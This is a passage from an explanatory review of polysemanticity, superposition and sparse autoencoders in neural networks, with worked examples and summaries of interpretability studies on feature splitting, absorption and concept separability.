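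In the compressed layer, each feature also adds −0.5 times its strength to the readouts of the other two. This unwanted contribution is called interference. A ReLU after the readout removes it whenever the total is negative, by setting that total to zero.

| Features present | Dog, wheel and snow readouts before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog and wheel | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
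| Dog at 1, wheel at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| Dog, wheel and snow | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that appears alone comes through perfectly. When two equally strong features appear together, each loses half its strength, and a strong feature can erase a weak one. Three equally strong features cancel out, leaving the same activations as an empty picture. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder, however complex, could tell a picture with those three features from an empty one.

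Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others and always at a strength of 1. The total squared error is 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, so on average

error of the compressed layer = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give dogs and wheels a neuron each and always guess the average value, p, for snow. That has an average error of p(1 − p). Sharing is better if p is below one third. At p = 0.01, the error from sharing is about 65 times smaller, but at p = 0.5 it is more than twice as large.

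### Superposition in toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training would find such arrangements. Their small networks had to squeeze a list of n features, x, into m numbers, h, and then recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a list of constants. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

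When features were usually present, the networks gave each of the m most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, the networks stored more than m of them along overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. Networks without the final ReLU never did this. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative constant in b lets it remove small positive interference too.

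Some trained networks arrived at the triangle of the compressed layer, and others at pairs of opposite directions, pentagons or tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such neat shapes are at least partly peculiar to the toy model. They measured how much of a dimension each feature gets with

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. In the rotated layer, each feature has a D of 1. In the compressed layer, each has 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds. The total is 2 in both layers, and it can never exceed the number of dimensions.

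*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) examines how best to divide this quantity among features. In its simplified model, the best solution often ignores a feature or gives it a whole dimension. Sharing a dimension can help in that model only if a feature's average fourth power is more than three times the square of its average second power. For a feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p and 0 otherwise, the ratio of the two is 1/p, so the feature must be nonzero less than a third of the time.

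Because of interference, a mediocre score from a linear classifier does not show that a layer represents a feature poorly. In the compressed layer, the best possible linear readout explains only two thirds of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the figure is above 99% at p = 0.01.

The number of features present at once matters more than the number stored. Shi and colleagues review proofs that a single linear readout that works for every combination of features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number present. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the activations can work with a width that grows in proportion to that number. Interference also makes a network easier to attack, because an attacker can choose many small overlaps that add up to a large error. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such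 attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

### What a full table leaves open

An entangled table with sound detections shows that the listed concepts do not correspond to single neurons. Superposition is a stronger claim, which requires evidence that the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions and that their values can be recovered.

A long concept list is not such evidence. If we added the label "object" for any picture with a dog or a wheel, it would fill a third column in the rotated layer's table, as long as dogs and wheels rarely appeared together, but the layer would still have only two features.

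The rotation of AlexNet's neurons described earlier is a real version of this example. It removed most of the unique detectors without adding features or losing information.

A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives a network a reason to align features with the neuron axes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, explains that there is no reason to expect this alignment where nothing in the architecture singles out those axes. The residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer, has no special axes, because rotating it and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

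Rotation alone could account for some of the large overlap that Haider and colleagues found between positive and negative film reviews in GPT-2, because their "neurons" were entries in that list.

The researcher Lawrence Chan argues for distinguishing polysemanticity from superposition because polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. If 10,000 neurons represent ten features, some rotation could give each feature its own axis, but no rotation could do this for a million features. Chan suggests that polysemanticity might also arise because a network represents features as non-linear patterns instead of directions, or memorises its data in a form that has no separate features.

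Confusing the terms can lead researchers to choose the wrong method. Methods for disentangling representations, such as those tested on the teapot pictures, generally assume fewer factors than dimensions. They may undo a rotation, but they cannot give each of three features its own axis in a layer with two neurons. Chan also warns that the standard toy model may be wrong in an important way, because it penalises even tiny interference that real networks could learn to ignore. Still, Chan expects superposition to cause a substantial share of polysemanticity and had no clear example of a real model where something else caused it.

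### Sharing with neurons to spare

In toy networks, polysemantic neurons can arise even when every feature could have its own neuron. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) traces this to the random initial weights. By chance, one neuron may respond slightly more than the others to two unrelated features. If training also rewards sparse activity, it strengthens each feature's most responsive neuron and weakens the rest, so the two features can end up on the same neuron.

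With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, and each pair starts with the same best neuron with probability 1/m. In half of those cases, the two features push the neuron in opposite directions, and both can stay. That gives

expected polysemantic neurons ≈ n² / 4m

For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and four even in a layer of 4,096. Experiments by the same researchers roughly matched these predictions. Counting each pole of these neurons separately would hide the fact that features share a neuron.

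The training data never showed two features at once, so sharing neurons didn't hurt these networks' performance. Features that often occurred together would probably move to separate neurons during training. Chan saw a related effect in networks that computed absolute values, which tended to learn polysemantic solutions even when they were wide enough to reach zero error.

Haider and colleagues mention another cause that does not depend on capacity. Language models split rare words into pieces, and the same piece can occur in words with unrelated meanings.

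### A trained network that does compress

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built a small network that computes more functions than it has neurons, and in which both counts are high. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), they trained 50 ReLU neurons to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 inputs, about two of which were active at a time. When they trained the network to minimise the usual squared error, it computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the other 50.

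They then minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. The network now computed all 100 functions about equally well. Each feature used between five and seven neurons, and each neuron served between 10 and 12 features. The best solution they tested without shared neurons had about 26 times the error. The task and the number of neurons were the same in both cases, so the training objective alone can determine whether a layer becomes entangled.

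They infer superposition from the low error on 100 functions, not from the two counts. An earlier network of this kind also seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Shi and colleagues report that later work traced its advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs in the task, and that the advantage disappeared when researchers removed the mixing. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) accepts that the version trained on fourth powers computes in superposition.

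The exact assignment of neurons to features had little effect on the network's error. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a new assignment with five neurons per feature and little overlap between features, and the resulting network had 1.12 times the trained network's error. Two networks could therefore have nearly identical counts and perform almost equally well even if few cells of their tables match.

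### Measuring how many dimensions a layer uses

The two counts do not show whether neurons vary independently or mostly rise and fall together. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, measure this with the covariance spectrum, which needs no concept labels:

1. Run many inputs through the network, record every neuron's activation and subtract each neuron's average.
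2. Calculate the covariance of every pair of neurons, which is the average product of their two values.
3. Find the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activations along one direction, and all the directions are at right angles.
4. Sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and fit a power law, λₖ ∝ k^α, where k is the rank.

The tenth direction has a tenth of the first one's variance if α is −1, and a hundredth if α is −2. A steep decline means that a few directions carry most of the variation, which suggests a redundant code, while a slow decline means that the layer uses many directions.

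Marshall and Kirchner fitted the line only to ranks 10 to 50, so α gives little information about the hundreds of weaker directions in a large layer. In the later layers of their image network, the spectrum clearly departed from a power law. They attribute this to error correction, which lets a network recover information after losing some neurons. Silencing more neurons at random during training made the effect stronger.

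The participation ratio summarises the whole spectrum as an effective number of dimensions:

PR = (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ²

Three identical neurons with a variance of 1 have covariance eigenvalues of 3, 0 and 0, so the ratio is 1. Three independent neurons with the same variance have eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1, so the ratio is 3. If an entangled layer has a ratio near 1, its neurons probably respond together to one broad property, such as brightness, that many concepts share.

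A high participation ratio does not distinguish rotation from superposition. If the features in the rotated and compressed layers are independent and equally variable, both layers have two equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 2. The spectrum shows that both layers use both of their dimensions, but not that the compressed layer has a third feature.

A low ratio can also mislead, because strong directions dominate it. In a layer of 768 dimensions with equal variances, the ratio is 768. Raising the variance of one direction to 100 times that of the others lowers the ratio to 70, although the other 767 directions carry as much information as before. A rare feature adds little variance, so it can barely affect the ratio even if it is important to the network.

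Estimating the number of features directly requires a way to find them. One method that Shi and colleagues describe uses the units of a sparse autoencoder. If unit k accounts for a share pₖ of the total activation, then

effective number of features = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Four equally active units give a count of 4, while four units with activity shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.6. Dividing this count by the number of neurons gives features per neuron, and a value above 1 suggests superposition. But the autoencoder may split one feature into several units, which inflates the count.

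In studies of adversarial training, whether the count rose or fell depended partly on the measure. A simpler estimate for toy models, based on the lengths of the feature directions, fell as the networks became more robust. The entropy-based count sometimes rose, mainly on simple tasks where the network had spare capacity.

### Depth and width in real models

Marshall and Kirchner found that the spectrum changes with depth. In an image autoencoder, α was slightly below −1 in the early layers, rose above −1 in the middle and fell below it again at the end. The middle layers therefore spread their activity over the most directions. In the language model GPT-2 XL, α stayed above −1 at every depth.

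Researchers scored written explanations for GPT-2 XL by how well they predicted activations. The scores for single neurons started fairly high, fell until about two thirds of the way through the model and then rose. The scores for random mixtures of neurons followed the opposite pattern, peaking where single neurons scored lowest. We would expect this if features in the layers around that point don't line up with single neurons. But a random mixture is unlikely to match one feature either, so its explanation may describe something broader, such as the topic of a text.

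In contrast, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises sparse probing as showing many features in superposition in early layers and dedicated neurons for high-level features in middle layers. The studies used different models and asked different questions. A neuron in an early layer may be easy to explain because it responds to a few particular tokens, even if recognising a phrase takes several such neurons.

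In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) asks where a transformer represents concepts before it produces an answer. Oskin trained nine copies of a GPT-2-sized model, with 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers, varying only the random seed. Five became usable. Their participation ratio averaged about 25 over the first seven layers and rose to 70 or more in the last.

The model's final step compares the residual stream with one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Oskin measured the angle between this output and each component's contribution to the stream. The contributions from attention, which moves information between tokens, stayed between 75 and 96 degrees from the output at every depth. Those from the feed-forward layers stayed at about 85 degrees until the last four layers, where the angle fell to about 55 degrees. The model therefore does most of its intermediate computation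 in directions that hardly affect the predicted token.

Oskin's explanation is that attention averages information from many tokens. If that information lay along the output directions, the predictions for neighbouring tokens would blur together. To test this, Oskin rotated the information that attention carries by 10 degrees towards the output directions. This did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size. Without the averaging, the two rotations did about equal damage.

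That is good evidence that mixing causes the harm. It does not explain why the feed-forward layers, which do not mix information between tokens, also write in those directions. Oskin suggests that they do so because the information they use is already in those directions.

The more important finding for a detection table is that the axes of this workspace are arbitrary. The concept directions turned together by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. After Oskin lined up the output directions of models with different seeds, their concept directions were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than chance. The residual stream behaves like the rotated layer on a larger scale, so a table made from one model may be of little use for finding which entries detect a concept in another. This does not apply to feed-forward neurons, where the activation function makes the axes special and Rosetta neurons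 recur across models.

The study also shows that the participation ratio is a poor predictor of a model's ability. Training that pushed every layer towards the output directions lowered the average ratio to 14, and inserting a fixed rotation halfway through the model raised it to 54. Both kinds of model scored close to the originals on the benchmarks. All of these models have about 125 million parameters and were trained on the same text, so larger models may behave differently.

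Evidence on width comes mostly from the output layer of language models. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a model with 768 dimensions has about 65 token directions per dimension, and many of them must overlap. In one toy model, the error from this overlap halves when the width doubles. Shi and colleagues report that the loss of real language models falls with width at a similar rate, with an exponent of 0.91 compared with the toy model's prediction of 1. Their comparison treats every token as a feature and leaves out the middle layers.

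Another experiment in the survey split neurons into a larger number of sparser ones without adding weights. Polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, especially where neurons had been most overloaded. This supports the idea that crowding is one cause of polysemanticity. But Shi and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from rotation or chance effects of training.

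### Explaining and editing an entangled layer

An accurate explanation of one neuron in an entangled layer has to list many concepts. In the network with 50 neurons and 100 features, one firing neuron narrows the possibilities to about 11 features. The whole set of firing neurons identifies the feature.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim confirmed this by taking the activation values that one feature produced on its own neurons and placing them on the neurons of a second feature. In every pair they tested, the strongest output switched to the second feature. The feature therefore depends much more on which neurons are active than on their exact activation values.

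Silencing neurons is a crude way to edit such a layer. Suppose a picture shows only a dog, and an engineer sets neuron A in the rotated layer to zero. The dog readout falls from 1 to 0.5, and the wheel readout rises from 0 to 0.5. In the 50-neuron network, silencing all the neurons of one feature would weaken up to about 54 other features.

Editing along a feature's direction works better. The engineer can multiply the dog direction by the dog readout and subtract the result from the activations. In the rotated layer, this removes the dog feature completely and leaves the wheel feature unchanged.

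In the compressed layer, the same edit distorts the wheel readout even when no dog is present. A wheel alone produces a dog readout of −0.5, so the edit changes the activations and lowers the wheel readout from 1 to 0.75. Applying the edit only when the dog readout is positive avoids this problem. If a dog and a wheel are both present, the conditional edit removes the dog and raises the wheel readout from 0.5 to 0.75, which is still below the correct value of 1.

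Researchers can also set the axes before training. Oskin picked axes at random, then trained models to keep the residual stream's entries along them uncorrelated. This worked in seven of eight runs and made text prediction only slightly worse. But uncorrelated axes can still have more than one meaning each. For example, each neuron in the rotated layer responds to both dogs and wheels, yet the two neurons are uncorrelated if the concepts are independent and equally variable.

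Editing along a direction also requires knowing the direction. Researchers can read it from the weights in a toy model, but in a trained network they have to estimate it, for example with a sparse autoencoder.

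## The same counts on sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained on the activations of one layer. It rewrites those activations as a longer list of numbers, one for each of its units, and only a few units are active for any input. Ideally, each unit represents one feature, so the SAE turns an entangled layer's activations into a nearly one-to-one code. Researchers can test this with a detection table whose rows are SAE units instead of the layer's neurons.

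### How an SAE rewrites one input

The compressed layer represents dogs, wheels and snow with only two neurons, so an SAE for it needs at least three units. Suppose that training has given each unit the direction of one feature. Let x be the layer's activations, z the units' scores, a their activations and x̂ the reconstruction. The SAE then works in three steps:

1. The encoder gives each unit a score: z = W_enc x + b_enc.
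2. An activation function turns most of the scores into zeros. In a ReLU SAE, a = ReLU(z).
3. The decoder multiplies each active unit's direction by its activation and adds up the results: x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

For a picture of a dog, x is (0.71, 0.71). If the constants b are zero, the scores are 1 for the dog unit and −0.5 for the other two. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns exactly the input, (0.71, 0.71). Both neurons responded to the dog, but only one SAE unit does. For pictures with one feature each, the SAE's table has a single "yes" in every row and column, whereas the layer's own table had a "yes" in every cell.

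Training a ReLU SAE minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

where λ sets the price of activity. For a feature of strength s with its own unit, the cheapest activation is s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the dog unit therefore activates at 0.9 instead of 1, and a feature weaker than 0.1 disappears from the list.

A Top-K SAE, which has no such penalty, keeps the K highest scores, applies a ReLU to them and sets the others to zero. If a dog and a wheel are both present at a strength of 1, their units each score 0.5. With K = 2 both units stay active, but with K = 1 one of them is set to zero. For either type of SAE, L0 is the average number of active units per input.

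If the number of units quadruples while every concept keeps the same number of detectors, the average concept coverage falls to a quarter, even if no unit has become more selective. That average is therefore a poor way to compare SAEs of different widths, or to compare an SAE with the layer it was trained on.

### SAE units and the model's own neurons

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with two language models, Gemma-2-2B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, on five collections of labelled text. For each concept, they took the 80 neurons or SAE units with the highest average activation. They then divided the number in every concept's set by the number in at least one.

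For four parts of speech, this overlap was about 38% among Gemma's neurons and 18% among the units of an SAE with about 16,000 units. An overlap of 38% means that 36 to 57 of each concept's 80 neurons were common to all four concepts, and 18% means that 18 to 37 units were. In all five collections, the overlap was lower still in an SAE with about 65,000 units.

Units that are highly active on all text add to this overlap, as in the comparison of film reviews. Fereidouni and colleagues also counted every unit that was active for any concept, and the wider SAE again had less overlap. Some units in both SAEs still responded to several concepts.

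To take account of separate activation ranges, the study also compared whole distributions of activations. For k concepts, let fᵢ be the distribution of a unit's activations on concept i, M the average of these distributions, and H the entropy in bits. The separability score is

D = √( [H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

It is 0 if the unit's activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions never overlap. For example, suppose a unit is always on for nouns and on for half of all verbs, with no other differences in strength. M is then "on" three quarters of the time, H(M) is 0.81, the average entropy is 0.5, and D is 0.56. These are the average scores for Gemma:

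| Labelled text | Model's neurons | SAE, 16,000 units | SAE, 65,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Types of name | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Part of this gain may come from rarely active units, because Fereidouni and colleagues give the maximum score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one concept. A unit that fires on 1% of nouns and no verbs therefore scores 1, but it would score only 0.07 if the formula counted its zeros as activations. Wide, sparse SAEs tend to have many such units.

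The "neurons" in this comparison are entries in the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary. The results therefore show that SAE units separate these concepts better than arbitrary axes do, but not that they would do so better than feed-forward neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports a similar improvement for models such as CLIP, using a benchmark based on a large user study. Sparsity and width had the most influence in those experiments.

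Better separation did make some edits more precise. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to erase one concept at a time by shrinking each activation according to how likely it was to come from that concept. For instance, an activation with an 80% chance of coming from a sports story keeps 20% of its strength. When they edited the wider SAE to erase a news topic, Gemma's accuracy on that topic fell by 60 percentage points more than its accuracy on the others. The difference was 35 points when they edited the model's neurons instead. For types of name, it was 51 points with the SAE and 8 with the neurons.

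When the researchers instead silenced whole units, choosing the wider SAE's most active ones for one part of speech, accuracy fell by 67.6 points both for that part of speech and for the others. Editing through an SAE can also damage the model's writing. In the DeepSeek model, applying the gentler method to parts of speech raised perplexity by 7.1 when done through the SAE, but by only 0.27 when done on the neurons.

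### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Changing an SAE's settings can change both counts even though the model stays the same. Zhang and colleagues studied this in Gemma-2-2B with a task that involved identifying first letters. The concepts were the 26 letters, and the inputs were 168,964 tokens made of English letters, each preceded by examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". The study covered 36 SAEs trained on the same layer, half ReLU and half Top-K, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 units and six levels of sparsity.

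Feature splitting occurs when a wider SAE replaces one broad unit with several narrower ones. A unit for words that begin with "s" might split into units for narrower groups, such as words that begin with "st" or "sh". If a unit needs only high precision to count as a detector, the neuron coverage of "s" rises, because each narrow unit fires mainly on words that begin with "s". If it also needs high recall, the neuron coverage can fall to zero, because no single unit fires on most of those words.

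The real splits were much finer than this. Zhang and colleagues took the set of tokens that activated a letter's unit in a Top-K SAE with 4,000 units and an L0 of 40. In the SAE with 65,000 units and the same L0, a median of 579 units had at least half of their tokens inside that set. Together, these units covered 75% of the set, with about two active on each covered token, so a typical unit covered only about 0.25% of the set.

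In feature absorption, a broad unit, such as one for words that begin with "s", fails to fire on some of those words, and a more specific unit fires on them instead. Training for sparsity encourages this because it favors one active unit over two. The broad unit loses recall and may no longer count as a detector of its letter, and the specific unit may have too little recall to count as one either.

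In the Top-K SAE with 4,000 units and an L0 of 40, the "s" unit had a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.76. It missed 682 of the test tokens that begin with "s". One other unit absorbed 306 of these, about a tenth of all the "s" tokens in the test, including "stal" and "stasis". That unit responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it responds to begin with "s".

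Absorption in these SAEs is an overlap between two of the SAE's own categories, although researchers usually describe it as a narrow concept taking over part of the broader concept that contains it. Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing units, and for every one, less than 70% of the tokens that activated it also activated the letter's unit. About half of the absorbing units' tokens did not begin with the letter. The human categories "begins with st" and "begins with s", by contrast, are nested.

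How often absorption happens depends heavily on sparsity. These are averages over the letters for the Top-K SAEs with 65,000 units, where "the letter's unit" is the one best aligned with a classifier for that letter:

| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters for which the unit fires on at least half of the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| Precision of the unit for its own letter | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
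| Chance that the unit fires when a narrower one does | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Share of the letter's tokens on which only a narrower unit fires | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The first row shows the unit's concept coverage with a recall cut-off of 0.5. It rises from 0.3 to 8.9 as more units become active at once, so the same layer can seem to have split, one-to-one or polysemantic codes for letters. The 1.0 in the middle column is misleading, because more than half of the tokens that activate the unit begin with another letter.

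Some misses occur because the SAE has no unit for the letter, not because of absorption. In the sparsest ReLU SAEs, for example, the chosen units fired on as little as 9% of their letter's tokens, and no other unit represented the letter on the rest.

### When one unit is enough

Zhang and colleagues also worked out which concepts SAE units could separate perfectly from everything else if researchers were free to choose the weights. A ReLU unit's score is a weighted sum plus a constant, so the unit fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. The answer depends on convex hulls. On a line, the convex hull of a set of points is the interval from the lowest to the highest, and on a flat surface it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Let C be the inputs that show the concept and D all the others. For a finite set of inputs, the conditions are:

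- One ReLU unit can separate the concept exactly when hull(C) and hull(D) have no point in common.
- Several ReLU units that all have to fire can separate it exactly when hull(C) contains no point of D.

For infinite sets, the conditions also have to take in the limit points of hull(D) and D.

For example, suppose a layer places cold days at −2, mild days at 0 and hot days at 2 on a line. One unit can separate "hot" with a boundary at 1. No single unit can separate "mild", because 0 lies inside the hull of the other days, which runs from −2 to 2. Two units can do it together if one fires above −1 and the other below 1. The first fires on mild and hot days and the second on cold and mild days, so both look polysemantic, but they fire together only on mild days.

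No number of ReLU units firing together can separate "extreme" days, meaning cold or hot ones, from mild days, because the hull of the extreme days contains the mild ones. A reader of the SAE could still recognise extreme days by checking whether a cold unit or a hot unit is active. Zhang and colleagues count only units that fire together, so their limit does not apply to concepts that an SAE has split into alternatives.

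They proved the two conditions for freely chosen weights, but training may not find such weights. To see what happens in practice, they trained SAEs on photographs from ten classes and on sentences from reviews with five star ratings, which gave 15 concepts. For each concept, they ranked the units by F1 score. They then counted the concept as detected only when the top k units were all active, and measured the F1 score for each k from 1 to 20.

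With ReLU SAEs, combining several units gave the best score for 13 of the 15 concepts. For the tench, a kind of fish, combining five units in one ReLU SAE raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.77. But when Zhang and colleagues included Top-K SAEs, a single Top-K unit gave the best overall score for 12 of the 15 concepts. One such unit reached an F1 of 0.98 for the tench.

A single Top-K unit can do better because its activity also depends on the other units' scores. Take three units on the temperature line, with K = 2. The first always scores 1, the second scores x + 2 and the third scores 2 − x. On a mild day (x = 0) the scores are 1, 2 and 2, so the first unit is inactive. On a cold day (x = −2) they are 1, 0 and 4, and on a hot day (x = 2) they are 1, 4 and 0, so the first unit is active on both. It detects "extreme" even though its own score never changes, which no combination of ReLU units firing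 together can do. The detection table would show a one-to-one match but not that the match depends on the other two units.

The figures of 13 and 12 come from the best scores across many widths and levels of sparsity, so they describe what SAEs can achieve rather than how a typical one performs. Combining more units does not always help. In very sparse SAEs, the units tend to cover different parts of a concept, so requiring several to fire together excludes more correct examples than false ones.

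### Units that almost match a letter

The letters give a better idea of how often a single unit matches a human concept. For each of the 26 letters in each of the 36 SAEs, Zhang and colleagues chose the most specific unit that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. They counted a match if at least 70% of the tokens the unit fired on began with that letter. Only 5% of the 936 pairs of SAE and letter had a match (9% for Top-K SAEs and 2% for ReLU SAEs). Choosing the unit with the highest F1 for each letter instead gave the same 5%.

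Most of the other units were too broad. In 55% of the pairs, the unit covered nearly all of the letter's tokens (median recall 0.97) and did not cover any other letter, but it fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter had. One unit for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Such units respond to something close to "the letter near the start", which was not on the list.

Counting only whether a unit covers a second letter would miss this problem, because 61% of the pairs pass that test. Explanations written by a language model had a similar weakness. A rule for the "b" unit scored 0.93 on a sample of new tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. The sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group, so a rule that was too broad lost few points.

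The SAEs also failed to preserve the relations between human concepts. Every token that begins with "tw" also begins with "t", but in one SAE the most specific unit covering "tw" was the unit for "w", which barely overlapped with the unit for "t". Across 58,104 such pairs of nested concepts, only 0.8% had a narrower unit inside a broader one. In 39% of the pairs, the two concepts shared a unit, and in 29%, neither unit contained the other. For prefixes alone, neither unit contained the other in 27% of pairs, but this fell to 1.4% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the prefixes with random subsets of the same size, so the small size of the narrower concepts doesn't fully explain the result.

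These results come from single tokens and their spelling, and the researchers set the 70% cut-offs by hand. Of the roughly 270,000 SAE units in the study, 89% matched no letter, prefix or pattern of spaces and capitals. Most units would therefore have a concept coverage of zero in a table of these concepts. They may still represent something else, and SAE units may match concepts such as topics or people better than they match spelling.

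### More matched concepts or closer matches

Denser SAEs may represent more of a concept list while matching each concept less closely. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* tested this on image networks, using concept bottleneck models as a reference. These models learn to make their predictions through a set of labelled concepts, which gives each concept a direction in activation space to compare with the directions of SAE units.

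When more units of a Top-K SAE could be active at once, the SAE as a whole recovered the labelled concepts better. A linear map from all its units predicted the concepts' activations more accurately, and combinations of its directions came closer to the concepts' directions. But the average unit was less similar to its nearest labelled concept. Widening the SAE had a similar effect, and the best balance was at about twice as many units as the layer has dimensions.

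Such an SAE can carry the information without having one unit per concept. In one test on photographs of birds, the linear map explained 96% of the variance in the labelled concepts. But when each SAE unit was replaced with its nearest labelled concept, the 20 most active units on a picture matched its 20 most active concepts with an F1 of only 0.09. An untrained SAE with random weights reached 85% of variance explained, which makes the 96% less impressive.

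Similarity may also decline because the measure averages over SAE units, so every unit for a feature that nobody labelled lowers the score. An SAE that added such units without changing its existing ones would seem to match the list less well. A detection table avoids this problem if researchers look at the best match for each concept and treat unmatched units separately.

### Detecting one concept and changing another

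A unit can respond to only one concept on the list and still affect several when somebody changes its activation. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods that identify concepts one at a time also keep them separate. They used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They could also make two labels, such as "positive" and "science", occur together more often.

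The SAE units did well when judged by what makes them fire. Most were informative about only one concept, so their concept coverage was low. But each concept was spread across several units, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy stopped rising. In DCI terms, disentanglement was high and completeness was low, which is what feature splitting would produce. Classifiers trained directly on labels identified the concepts better than the SAEs did, except when two labels almost always occurred together.

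Mueller and colleagues then chose the unit most correlated with each value of a concept, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest normal activation. Classifiers on the model's final layer measured how far each value moved. The selectivity score is

selectivity = change in the target / sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts

where every change counts as positive. A score of 1 means that the target moved as much as all the values of the other concepts combined. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the main SAEs and the two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Each target had between seven and nine values to compete with, so a score of 0.25 means that a typical unrelated value moved roughly half as much as the target. Some units did much better, with a highest score of 1.67 for a related measure of how little other units affect a concept.

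Interaction between units does not explain the side effects. When Mueller and colleagues changed two units at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the effects of changing each unit alone, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every test.

The compressed layer shows how both results can be true. Adding the dog direction at a strength of 1 raises the dog readout by 1 and lowers the wheel and snow readouts by 0.5 each. The selectivity is 1/(0.5 + 0.5), or 1, even though the dog unit is a perfect detector. The effects of two such changes also add up exactly before any ReLU. Mueller and colleagues did not show that overlapping directions caused the side effects they found. The unit that detects a concept may also differ from the one that controls its use in the output, and activations of five times the normal maximum may cause damage that a smaller change would not.

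### What carries over to the model

If a detector in an SAE's table picks out a concept on new inputs, the model's layer contains the information needed to do so, because the encoder receives only that layer's activations. With a ReLU SAE, a single direction and a threshold are enough to read this information. A Top-K unit gives weaker evidence about directions because whether it activates also depends on the other units.

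A missing detector is much less informative. Most letters had no single matching SAE unit, but a linear classifier on the same Gemma activations identified the first letter of 95.8% of test tokens. On the ten classes of photographs, a linear classifier reached an average F1 of about 0.998 on its own training data, while the best combinations of SAE units reached 0.90 for Top-K and 0.75 for ReLU. The comparison is uneven because the classifiers were trained with labels and the SAEs were not, but the activations clearly contained information that the SAE tables would have missed.

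SAE units can also detect a concept that the SAE did not learn as a separate feature. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on all the photographs except those of tench, then looked for units that could detect the fish. The best combination of Top-K units still reached an F1 of 0.80. Features learned from the other nine classes were enough to recognise many of the tench, so a good match does not show that either network has a separate representation of the fish.

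A cleaner table also does not show that the layer was in superposition, because an SAE with two units could produce one for the rotated layer too. According to the concept-cone study, small changes in sparsity, width or starting weights can produce very different sets of units that reconstruct the activations about equally well, so the units are not a unique inventory of what the model represents. Researchers can have more confidence in a unit that recurs across several SAEs, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses the unit's direction.
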